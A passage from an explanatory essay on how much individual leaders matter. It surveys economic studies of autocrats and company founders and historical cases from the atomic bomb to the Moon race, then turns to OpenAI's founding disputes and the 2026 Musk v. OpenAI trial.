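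Jones and Olken's test also can't show whether autocrats do more good than harm. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) counts the autocrats under whom growth was significantly higher or lower than average, using data from 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Chance alone should put about 2.5% of autocrats in each group. Growth was significantly higher under 3.3% of autocrats, which is not clearly different from chance, and significantly lower under 6.8%. The few autocrats with high growth mostly seem to have inherited it, since growth in the five or ten years after they took power was no better than before. Growth did fall when the autocrats with low growth took over.

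Rizio and Skali's basic comparison is fairly crude. It measures growth during a leader's term against the average for all countries and years, and attributes the whole difference to the leader. An autocrat in a country that would have grown slowly under anyone may therefore count as a bad ruler. However, the same flaw should also create false successes in countries that would have grown fast anyway, and there were hardly more successes than chance would produce. So unconstrained power seems to make a leader matter more, but it is unlikely to raise growth.

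### Chief executives in hospital

Companies provide many more cases than countries do. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by 5.8% of its average level, or about half a percentage point. A bad choice of successor can't explain this result, because the same person usually runs the company before and after an illness. Hospital stays by other senior managers had roughly half the effect.

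People often stay off work long after they leave hospital, which may explain why the effect of ten days in hospital seems so large. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

A failing company might make its boss ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only illnesses that don't come from stress. A boss might also put off treatment until business is slow, so they repeated it with only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait. The results were similar each time.

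The effect was large in family firms and in firms without a board, which fits the finding about rulers without parties or legislatures. It was also larger in growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and frontier AI companies have both features. But the Danish companies were small and medium-sized, according to INSEAD, Bennedsen's business school. The study measures the loss of a manager's time, so it can't show what would happen if someone with different aims took over permanently.

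### Founders of young companies

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied the permanent loss of a founder. Among 16,127 Norwegian firms that started with one majority shareholder, they found 205 in which that person later died. They matched each of these with a similar firm started in the same year whose founder lived, and compared how the two changed. A founder's death reduced the firm's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of going bankrupt. Becker and Hvide had expected the firms to dip and then recover, but they found no sign of recovery even four or five years later.

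The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. It counts as a founder anyone who held at least 10% of a firm when it began, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Among larger startups, a founder's death cut sales by about 60% on average. In the 2015 draft, though, firms with only five to eight employees were in the second-largest fifth. In that draft, Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth, possibly because those firms varied so much.

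Any sudden change at the top is disruptive, so some of the damage might come from the disruption rather than the loss of that particular person. Becker and Hvide tested this by comparing the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who hadn't. The founders' deaths did much more harm. According to Monash Business School, the effect was smaller when the founder had put up money but did not work in the business. *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2021) also found that losing a founder is especially damaging to American startups.

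Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that replacing founders improved performance. They studied startups with venture capital, whose investors often replace the founder with an outside manager. A simple comparison links replacement with worse performance, perhaps because investors step in when a startup is already struggling. Ewens and Marx therefore estimated the effect using changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. The changes made outside managers easier or harder to hire, for reasons unrelated to any one startup.

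The two results can both be right, because investors choose which founders to replace and can line up a successor first, whereas sudden deaths happen to good and bad founders alike and leave no time to prepare. Whether a company suffers from losing its founder seems to depend a lot on whether a capable replacement is available. A frontier AI company can presumably find one more easily than a Norwegian firm with six employees.

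None of these studies measure the effect of founding the organization. Becker and Hvide give the example of a restaurant whose founder chooses the street corner, the menu and the staff. If the founder later died and the restaurant carried on as before, a study of the death would find no effect, although the restaurant wouldn't exist without the founder. Similarly, if Amodei left Anthropic, a study of his departure would miss the effect of his having started it.

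### How share prices react

For bigger companies, researchers often use share prices to gauge what investors think. They predict how a company's share price would have moved on a given day from its movements over the previous year, then subtract the prediction from the actual movement. The difference is called the abnormal return. When a chief executive dies unexpectedly, the abnormal return is roughly shareholders' estimate of how much better or worse the executive was than the likely successor.

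Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, examined 240 unexpected deaths at American listed companies between 1950 and 2009. Shares fell by an average of only 0.92% on the day, because large rises and falls partly offset each other. When Melvin Gordon, the 95-year-old head of the sweet maker Tootsie Roll, died in 2015, the company's value rose by 7%, or about $140 million, as Gilroy (2016) reported in *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance*. The typical size of the reaction, whether up or down, from four days before the death to two days after rose from 2.8% in 1950–1969 to 7% in 1990–2009, according to Lehigh University's *Sudden CEO Deaths Rock the Stock Market, Now More Than Ever*. This shows that investors came to believe chief executives mattered more. It is weaker evidence that they did matter more,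 since investors, like anyone else, may overestimate the importance of famous bosses.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) checked whether investors were right. It covers 449 deaths of chief executives at American listed companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. After a sudden death, the company's shares fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. The table shows average abnormal returns over four days by group.

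| Sudden deaths | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All chief executives | −1.0% |
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

Among chief executives in general, the youngest third were under 59 and the oldest third were over 65. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad founders. Some of these groups must be small, since there were only 152 sudden deaths. Age, company size and the other recorded characteristics also explain little of the variation.

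Investors' first reactions were fairly well informed. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share price reactions had a failure rate 8.5 percentage points higher than similar companies whose chief executive had not died. For the third with the best reactions, the rate was 5.7 points lower. As with Jones and Olken's rulers, the good and bad effects cancelled out, so average profitability hardly changed. This helps explain why Fee, Hadlock and Pierce's earlier study of 109 deaths found no unusual changes in performance.

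### From ordinary companies to the AI race

Musk's control of SpaceX and Zuckerberg's control of Meta resemble the power of an autocrat with few constraints. Leaders seem to matter most in countries without parties and in firms without boards, and Jenter and colleagues found that changes in performance varied unusually widely after founders died. This is reasonable evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg make more difference to their companies than ordinary chief executives would, though it doesn't show whether the difference is good or bad. The comparison is limited because researchers and customers can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country.

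The share price studies give conflicting predictions about the founders. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are all under 59, and SpaceX and Anthropic listed only in 2026, so by those measures losing a founder should lower the share price. But these companies are among the largest in the world, and for large companies the average share price reaction to a death was slightly positive. No group in the data consists of very large, recently listed companies with young founders.

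Statistics on the AI companies themselves can't settle the matter either. There are about half a dozen founders, and none has died in office. Some people have left the companies or lost their jobs, but usually because of a dispute or a better offer, so the timing was far from random. Even a random departure would be a single case, and AI companies' fortunes probably vary more from year to year than countries' growth does.

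The method also assumes that the death doesn't affect the comparison firms. That is a safe assumption when a small Norwegian firm loses its founder, but not when a frontier AI company does, because its few rivals would try to hire its researchers and win its customers. Suppose that a founder's death cut one company's research output by 20%, and that rivals gained three-quarters of what it lost. Total research output across the companies would fall by only 5% of what that company used to produce. A study of the company alone would therefore find an effect four times as large as the founder's effect on total output.

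Pierre Azoulay and co-authors found something similar in science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they report that after eminent life scientists died prematurely, their collaborators published less in the scientists' fields, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists while they were alive. If AI works the same way, a dominant founder's death could hurt the company and still speed up the field or change its direction. However, entering frontier AI takes billions of dollars, not just a grant and a laboratory, so existing rivals would probably fill most of the gap.

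Growth, profits and share prices are also the wrong outcomes to measure for many questions about the race. If a founder delays a risky model and loses sales, the loss will count as bad leadership in a study of profits, where caution could look the same as incompetence.

An effect on one outcome doesn't imply an effect on another. Jones and Olken found that growth and inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending or trade. They also found no unusual change in wars, the closest thing in their data to a race between rivals. Wars are rare, though, so the study may have had too few cases to detect a change.

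## Earlier technology races: the bomb, radar, missiles, submarines and space

Races between great powers are too rare to study with the statistical methods that work for rulers and chief executives, but historians have documented a few closely. For each person credited with a breakthrough, we can ask what they did, who else was close to doing it, and how much time they gained or lost. The estimate of time is usually a guess, though records of rivals' work can narrow it.

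### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission just before Christmas 1938, barely ahead of researchers elsewhere. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) quotes the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought Americans would have discovered it within weeks if the Germans had kept it secret.

The US government was slow to pay for work on an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1939, the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt, warning him that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany was probably working on it. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) reports that Roosevelt took over two months to see the friend carrying the letter. He then set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. The committee's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000.

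Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, doubts that the letter made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and something like the committee might have formed anyway. By early 1941 the committee thought a bomb was possible but unlikely to arrive soon. The Nuclear Museum considers the letter vital and points out that Roosevelt quickly set up the committee. Wellerstein's argument seems stronger, because the committee had to lose control of the work before the project became serious. The letter may still have sped up Szilard and Enrico Fermi's reactor experiments by some months, which the $6,000 supported, though private foundations paid for most uranium research at the time.

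A much stronger push came from Britain. In July 1941 a British government group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, would be enough for a bomb. It thought existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which could be ready in about two years. American reviewers had just told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, that they could promise no immediate applications. Now he had a specific plan from scientists he respected. Briggs had also received the British papers but had not acted on them. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this when he flew to the United States that August to find out why the Americans had not responded, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*.

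Bush's main contribution was his access to Roosevelt. In June 1940, after winning over Roosevelt's closest adviser, he needed less than ten minutes with the president to get approval for a national research committee. On 9 October 1941 he took the British findings to Roosevelt without waiting for the latest American review. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible on research, but to come back before producing anything. Lawrence and several colleagues were also pressing for a faster programme and could have carried the message, but Bush, unlike them, already reported directly to the president.

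In September 1942 the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge of the atomic bomb project. Colonel James Marshall, another engineer, had held a similar job that summer, so the two can be compared. Marshall had put off buying a production site in Tennessee. Within two days of his appointment, Groves acted to buy the site and got the project a higher priority for scarce materials. The comparison slightly overstates Groves's own contribution, because Bush and the Army changed officers to speed up the work and also set up a clearer chain of command.

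In November 1942 Groves and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge and took three other methods of making bomb material to full scale without building pilot plants first. They didn't have to choose a single best method because the project, which eventually cost about $2.2 billion, had enough money to be wrong about one or two of them. The centrifuge later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

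Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project. Several people probably each sped it up by months, which may have mattered a great deal because the first test took place in July 1945, when the war was nearly over.

Fear of Germany drove much of this hurry. The German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, but the Americans had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. Germany had a famous scientific leader in Werner Heisenberg, but it lacked a coherent government strategy and many of its best physicists had fled, according to TIME. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The MAUD report, which had got the American programme moving, may also have helped the Soviet one. British discussions of the report had probably first alerted Soviet intelligence, according to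 the Department of Energy.

### Radar and a private backer

Alfred Loomis is the closest historical match to a tycoon who pays for frontier research himself. He made his fortune in an investment bank that financed electric utilities, and in the 1920s he turned a mansion in Tuxedo Park, New York, into a private laboratory. According to *Alfred Lee Loomis*, a memoir by his close friend, the physicist Luis Alvarez, Loomis worked there on ultrasound, accurate clocks and brain waves, and later retired from banking to do science full-time. During the Depression he also secretly paid the publication fees of physicists who couldn't afford them.

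In 1939 Loomis began building a microwave radar set, one of only two in the United States. The short wavelength of microwaves allows more precise detection with smaller antennas. In 1940 a British mission arrived with the cavity magnetron, a far more powerful source of microwaves, which John Randall and Harry Boot had invented in Oliphant's laboratory in Birmingham. Loomis saw at once that it made his own design obsolete, and he dropped it.

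Loomis chaired the microwave committee in Bush's new research organisation. Several corporations wanted the radar work, but he decided it needed a new laboratory that could draw on industry, universities and the military, according to Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*. This became the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Lawrence recruited the scientists, and Loomis arranged for industry to supply the equipment. In November 1940 Loomis closed his own laboratory so that its staff could join the new one.

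Radar didn't depend on Loomis. The US Army, the US Navy and Robert Watson-Watt in Britain had each invented it independently, and the magnetron was British. Without Loomis, the corporations would presumably have got the contracts and built microwave radar somewhat later, or less well. He probably had more influence on how the work was organised than on whether it happened. His years of private research were useful mainly because he could recognise a better device and because leading physicists already trusted him. It probably also helped that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was his cousin.

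Loomis's most personal technical contribution was Loran, a system that let ships and aircraft find their position by comparing the arrival times of radio pulses from several stations. His collection of precision clocks gave him the idea of having a master station control the others. British engineers were developing a similar system, Gee, at about the same time.

Alvarez, a friend of Loomis, calls him one of the century's most influential physical scientists. *Tuxedo Park*, a Physics Today review of a Loomis biography, is more measured. It credits him with helping greatly in the early phases of the Radiation Laboratory and, to a lesser extent, with the beginnings of the bomb project.

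### Ballistic missiles

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that leaves the atmosphere and falls on a target thousands of kilometres away. In the traditional story, American Air Force officers favoured bombers and neglected missiles until a few determined outsiders forced them to change. The historian Edmund Beard argued in 1976 that the United States could have had an ICBM considerably earlier. Gainor (2011) disputes this in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, arguing that early atomic bombs were too heavy and too weak to make an ICBM worthwhile, and that the hydrogen bomb was the decisive change.

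In 1951 the Air Force asked the manufacturer Convair to study a missile that could carry a 3,600-kilogram warhead and land within 460 metres of its target, according to the Air Force historian Jacob Neufeld (1990). *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) reports that Convair thought this might need a rocket 49 metres long with five or six engines. In early 1953 the mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller predicted a hydrogen bomb that would weigh less than a ton and be fifty times as powerful as the warhead originally planned for the missile.

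Bernard Schriever, an Air Force colonel, heard them mention this at a meeting and went to Princeton to check it with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner, a young businessman who had just become the Air Force's senior civilian official for research, made the same trip twelve days later. Gardner then recruited a committee of scientists under von Neumann. In February 1954 the committee recommended speeding up the missile, by then called Atlas, and in March the Air Force agreed. Schriever took charge of the programme.

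The new bomb only partly explains the committee's advice. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a bomb fifty times as powerful does similar damage from about 3.7 times as far away. That would justify relaxing the required accuracy from 460 metres to about 1.7 kilometres. Von Neumann's committee relaxed it to between 3.7 and 5.6 kilometres. By Gainor's account, a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, relaxed it only to about 900 metres. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has suggested that the original requirement was too strict and may have reflected the Air Force's preference for bombers. The committee's judgement therefore mattered as well as the physics, and Beard may have been partly right.

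Like von Neumann's committee, RAND concluded that an ICBM was feasible and that the programme should speed up. The physicist Bruno Augenstein had essentially finished RAND's report by November 1953 and briefed the committee in December, so the two reports weren't completely independent. The Air Force's generals also had their own motive, because they feared losing the missile to the Army if they resisted.

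Augenstein thought that more money and a higher priority could produce a working missile before 1960, five years ahead of the existing plan. Gardner can't take credit for all five years. If he had never taken the job, someone else might have acted on RAND's report, and the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 would almost certainly have forced the Air Force to hurry. The launch came three and a half years after the Air Force's decision, so that is a reasonable upper limit on how much later the work would have started without him, though a year or so seems more likely.

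Gardner resigned in 1956 in disgust at budget cuts, but Atlas still first flew successfully in December 1957. The Soviet Union had also formally approved an ICBM in 1954, without knowing that lightweight hydrogen bombs were possible, and its R-7 flew successfully four months before Atlas.

### Nuclear submarines

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, led the effort to put a nuclear reactor in a submarine. According to The New York Review of Books, an early estimate was that a workable power plant might take twenty years or more, but the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, was launched less than eight years later, in January 1954. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) presents Rickover as the person who drove the project and persuaded both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission to back it.

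Many naval officers disliked Rickover. In 1952 the Navy Secretary gave him a medal for what the Secretary called the most important development work in the Navy's history, and the next day a selection board began meeting that refused for a second time to make him an admiral, according to TIME's *The Man in Tempo 3*. Captains rejected twice normally had to retire. The following year a Senate committee held up the promotion of 39 other captains until the Navy explained why it had passed him over. The Navy Secretary then ordered a new board to choose one rear admiral with expertise in nuclear propulsion, TIME reported, and Rickover was the obvious candidate. A later statement supporting his promotion to four-star admiral, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, acknowledges that without Congress he might have retired as a captain.

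Congress's intervention probably made little difference to Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, because by early 1953 workers had been building it for months and its prototype reactor was almost ready to run. The intervention mattered much more over the next three decades, because Rickover didn't retire until 1982, after 63 years of service. He interviewed every prospective officer for a nuclear ship, and the Nuclear Museum considers him largely responsible for the Navy's record of no reactor accidents. He also favoured reactors cooled by pressurised water, which later became the most common kind in civilian power stations.

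The twenty-year estimate overstates how indispensable Rickover was. The Soviet Union approved its own nuclear submarine in 1952 and had it running under nuclear power in July 1958. If a less experienced programme could do this in six years, twenty years was far too pessimistic. Some of the progress in submarines also had nothing to do with Rickover. As the Naval Submarine League notes, the Navy was separately testing a hull designed for high speed underwater. In 1959 it combined that hull with a standard nuclear power plant.

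### Von Braun, Korolev and the Moon

Wernher von Braun, who had developed the V-2 rocket for Nazi Germany, was working for the US Army in 1955 when the White House announced plans for a satellite. The government chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over his Redstone. According to the historian Walter McDougall, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, officials wanted to avoid any association with the Third Reich. In September 1956 a version of Redstone flew more than 5,000 kilometres, and with a live upper stage it could probably have put a small satellite into orbit. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on an R-7 rocket in October 1957, Vanguard exploded on the launch pad that December, and von Braun's rocket launched the first American satellite in January 1958.

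Von Braun could probably have launched a satellite for the United States a year before Sputnik, but officials chose not to use him. Even so, his reputation has grown larger than his role. According to Gainor, the historian Roger Launius has criticised earlier histories for overstating what von Braun's team did for American rocketry and neglecting others, including the Air Force.

Sergei Korolev designed the R-7, which was a poor weapon because its size made it slow and expensive to launch. But it could lift much more than Atlas, which made it an excellent space rocket. Korolev used it to launch the first satellite and, in 1961, the first person in space. Soviet leaders kept his name secret. He died during surgery in January 1966, and the Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon.

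Korolev's death is close to a natural experiment in how much one leader matters, though it is only a single case. His deputy and successor, Vasily Mishin, had less political influence and was a weaker manager. But most of the programme's serious problems predated Korolev's death. The Soviet leadership approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy committed the United States to one, and then gave it much less money than the Americans were spending. It also divided the work between rival design bureaus, letting another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, run a separate project to fly people around the Moon.

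Korolev was also one of the rivals. He fell out with Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuels to use, and had to turn to a bureau that mainly built aircraft engines. Its engines were comparatively small, so the first stage of his Moon rocket, the N1, needed 30, compared with five for the American Saturn V, which von Braun's team designed. The Americans also built stands to test-fire the entire first stage before a flight, but the Soviet programme built none for the N1, to save time and money.

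All four N1 launches failed, the last in November 1972, 40 months after the first American landing. Korolev's death would explain the defeat only if it had delayed the programme by well over three years, which is hard to believe given the programme's late start and its engines. Lack of money and the rivalry between bureaus are better explanations. The race to fly a crew around the Moon without landing was much closer. An uncrewed Soviet spacecraft flew around the Moon and returned to Earth in September 1968, three months before American astronauts orbited it, so Korolev might have made the difference had he lived.

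### Timing, design and outcome

The dates on which the leading states reached each goal give some idea of how long the world would have waited without the winner.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Submarine under nuclear power | United States, January 1955 | Soviet Union, July 1958 | 42 months |
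| Successful ICBM flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, December 1957 | 4 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | None | No second landing |

The gaps are imperfect estimates. Without the leader, the follower might have taken longer, because the second state often hurried in response to the first and Soviet spies copied much of the American bomb. But someone else in the leading state might have stepped in sooner. In four of the five cases, a rival matched the achievement within about four years. The Moon landing is the exception, probably because it was very expensive and had little military use, so rivals had no strong reason to repeat it.

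Individuals mostly seem to have affected when a technology arrived, by months or perhaps a year or two. That can matter if there is a deadline, such as the end of a war, or if two rivals are close. Their design choices could have longer-lasting effects. Rickover's reactors and Korolev's R-7 rocket shaped their industries for decades, and descendants of the R-7 still fly. It is much harder to find a case in which one person determined whether a major power got a technology at all.

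Bush's influence depended heavily on the war and Roosevelt's backing. During the war he could get a decision from the president in minutes. Afterwards, with much the same ability and reputation, he led a board meant to coordinate military research. By Gainor's account, it achieved little for missiles because the armed services refused to give up control of their own programmes.

### The trouble with famous winners

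All of these people are famous, at least among historians, and nearly all because their projects succeeded. A fair test would also include people with similar talent, money and access whose projects failed. One candidate is K.T. Keller, an industrialist whom President Truman appointed as the military's "missile czar" in 1950. Keller hurried anti-aircraft missiles into production but did little for long-range ones, which hardly anyone considered a priority then. If he had been appointed three years later, when the hydrogen bomb was ready, he might now have Gardner's reputation.

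Fame is also a poor guide to who contributed what. One of the hardest problems for ICBMs was that warheads burned up when re-entering the atmosphere. In 1952 Julian Allen, a government engineer in California, realised that a blunt nose would push much of the heat into the air. Gainor thinks historians have given him far too little credit. Einstein, by contrast, got too much credit for the bomb. The American government inserted his letter into many early copies of its official report on the bomb, and Wellerstein suspects the government wanted to justify the weapon by associating it with a well-known pacifist.

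These biases probably make individuals look more important than they were, although they also hide anyone who quietly prevented or delayed something.

### Working for the state

Most of these people worked for a government or spent its money, which limits the comparison with today's AI founders. Officials could replace Marshall with Groves and refuse von Braun's satellite. Rickover was harder to remove, but only because he had allies in Congress. No American official can dismiss Musk from SpaceX, though the government is a customer.

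State funding also meant that governments decided whether there would be a race. Szilard could warn Roosevelt, but he couldn't have raised $2.2 billion from investors and built the bomb himself. A modern founder can raise far more than Loomis had, so founders today may be able to do more to begin or widen a race than these cases suggest. Once a race is under way, however, any one founder may have less influence over it than Groves did. Groves had no domestic competitor trying to build the same bomb, whereas a founder who leaves or slows down today has several rivals in the same country with their own money and chips.

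## Why the founders entered the race: letters, diaries and the OpenAI trial

Musk and Altman added one of those rivals when they co-founded OpenAI in 2015. The reasons they gave publicly were mostly about safety and keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Readers can check those reasons against their private messages, many of which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* while Musk was suing it. Lawyers revealed more at the trial in 2026. The record is good for Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, but much thinner for the other founders, including Hassabis, who appears mainly as someone the others feared.

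### Google, DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind. The sale gave Hassabis access to far more computing power than a startup could have afforded. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs (the chips that train AI models). He estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever was guessing about a competitor and asking for money, but OpenAI clearly had far fewer GPUs than Google.

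The sale also gave one company two of the strongest AI laboratories in the world. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering if anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If not, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to The Verge (2024). Altman assumed that AI would arrive whatever he did, and that a new laboratory could change only who built it.

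Safety was part of the plans from the start. In November 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit whose board would have to approve releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted to write this requirement into researchers' contracts. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. So the nonprofit structure, later central to his lawsuit, was not his first choice.

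Musk was also the most alarmed about DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Sutskever that its chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". Sutskever answered that nobody could build human-level AI yet because key ideas were missing. He was right about the timing. An exaggerated view of a rival's progress still gave people a reason to hurry, as American fears of a German atomic bomb had.

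Scientific ambition is just as visible in these emails, particularly Sutskever's. He called it "magical" that AI systems could improve by competing against each other, and predicted in 2017 that robotics would be completely solved within three years. He was so excited about the research that he would probably have wanted to do it even if he hadn't been worried about Google.

### The quarrel over who would control OpenAI

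By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations wouldn't be enough. Sutskever wrote that the smallest computing cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run over the next year. He also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in all areas, would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

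Musk agreed that something had to change. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in July, Musk said a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right now. A week later he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and called it "another reason to change course". In reply, Brockman proposed that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project at some unknown date. In August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

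They then spent about six weeks arguing over the terms. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50–60% of the shares, according to messages and recollections that OpenAI published. He also wanted to appoint four directors, with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever holding three seats. OpenAI's summary quotes his statement that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The original sentence continues, "but this will change quickly". Musk expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, which would have reduced his four seats from 57% of the votes to 33% or 25%.

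OpenAI's summary is therefore a little unfair to Musk, but his promise was also weaker than it looked. Under his proposal, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Once Musk had appointed his four directors, any two of them could have preserved his majority by blocking new members.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the terms, but on 20 September 2017 they wrote to Musk and Altman that the terms would let Musk end up with absolute control over AGI. They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", because they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

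The same day, Musk replied that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Each side can use this exchange, because Musk objected to the use of his donations for a private company, but only after his colleagues had refused to let him run that company.

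In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". By OpenAI's account, he proposed merging it into Tesla and its staff refused. He left the board in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at 0% and told it to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier, Altman had mentioned that he was negotiating to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI had apparently been renting computers from Google, the company it was founded to beat.

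In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. It sent Musk the announcement in advance. OpenAI says his only comment was a request to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new arm.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal during the negotiations. In August 2017 he was weighing money against the mission of benefiting humanity, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. One entry from that year reads, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about it in court. In an earlier deposition, Brockman had conceded that becoming a billionaire "definitely mattered" to him, though as a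 secondary motive, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

The most damaging entry in Brockman's journal dates from November 2017, around the time of a meeting with Musk. Brockman wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the nonprofit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers treated this as a confession. But Brockman was objecting to converting OpenAI without Musk, and Musk left voluntarily more than a year before the for-profit arm existed. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought one possible reading of the journal supported Musk's fraud claim, and she quoted it when she refused to dismiss the case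 before trial.

Brockman's journal is convincing evidence that money was one of his motives, and the September letter supports this. In it, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had driven their decisions and was why they hadn't resisted Musk's demands for control sooner. It is harder to tell how much difference the money made, because Brockman had two reasons to want a for-profit company. It would make him rich, and it would pay for the computers OpenAI needed.

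Decisions are better evidence of motives when those motives conflict. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing OpenAI's main backer by refusing Musk's terms, and in the letter they offered to give up equity and be easy to fire. This suggests that their fear of one-person control was sincere. Musk's choices suggest that he cared more about control than about money. He left when he couldn't have control, and OpenAI says he turned down equity several times afterwards. He may have thought the equity would be worthless, though, since he was predicting that OpenAI would fail.

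### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and covered three of his dozens of claims. The main claim, breach of charitable trust, was that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million he gave for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them by investing.

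Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to unwind the for-profit structure. He also sought about $150 billion for charity, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk's damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, and many reports use that figure instead.

Jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He also attacked Altman's honesty, citing former directors' testimony about the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. Altman admitted under questioning that he had occasionally lied, and five witnesses called him dishonest, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

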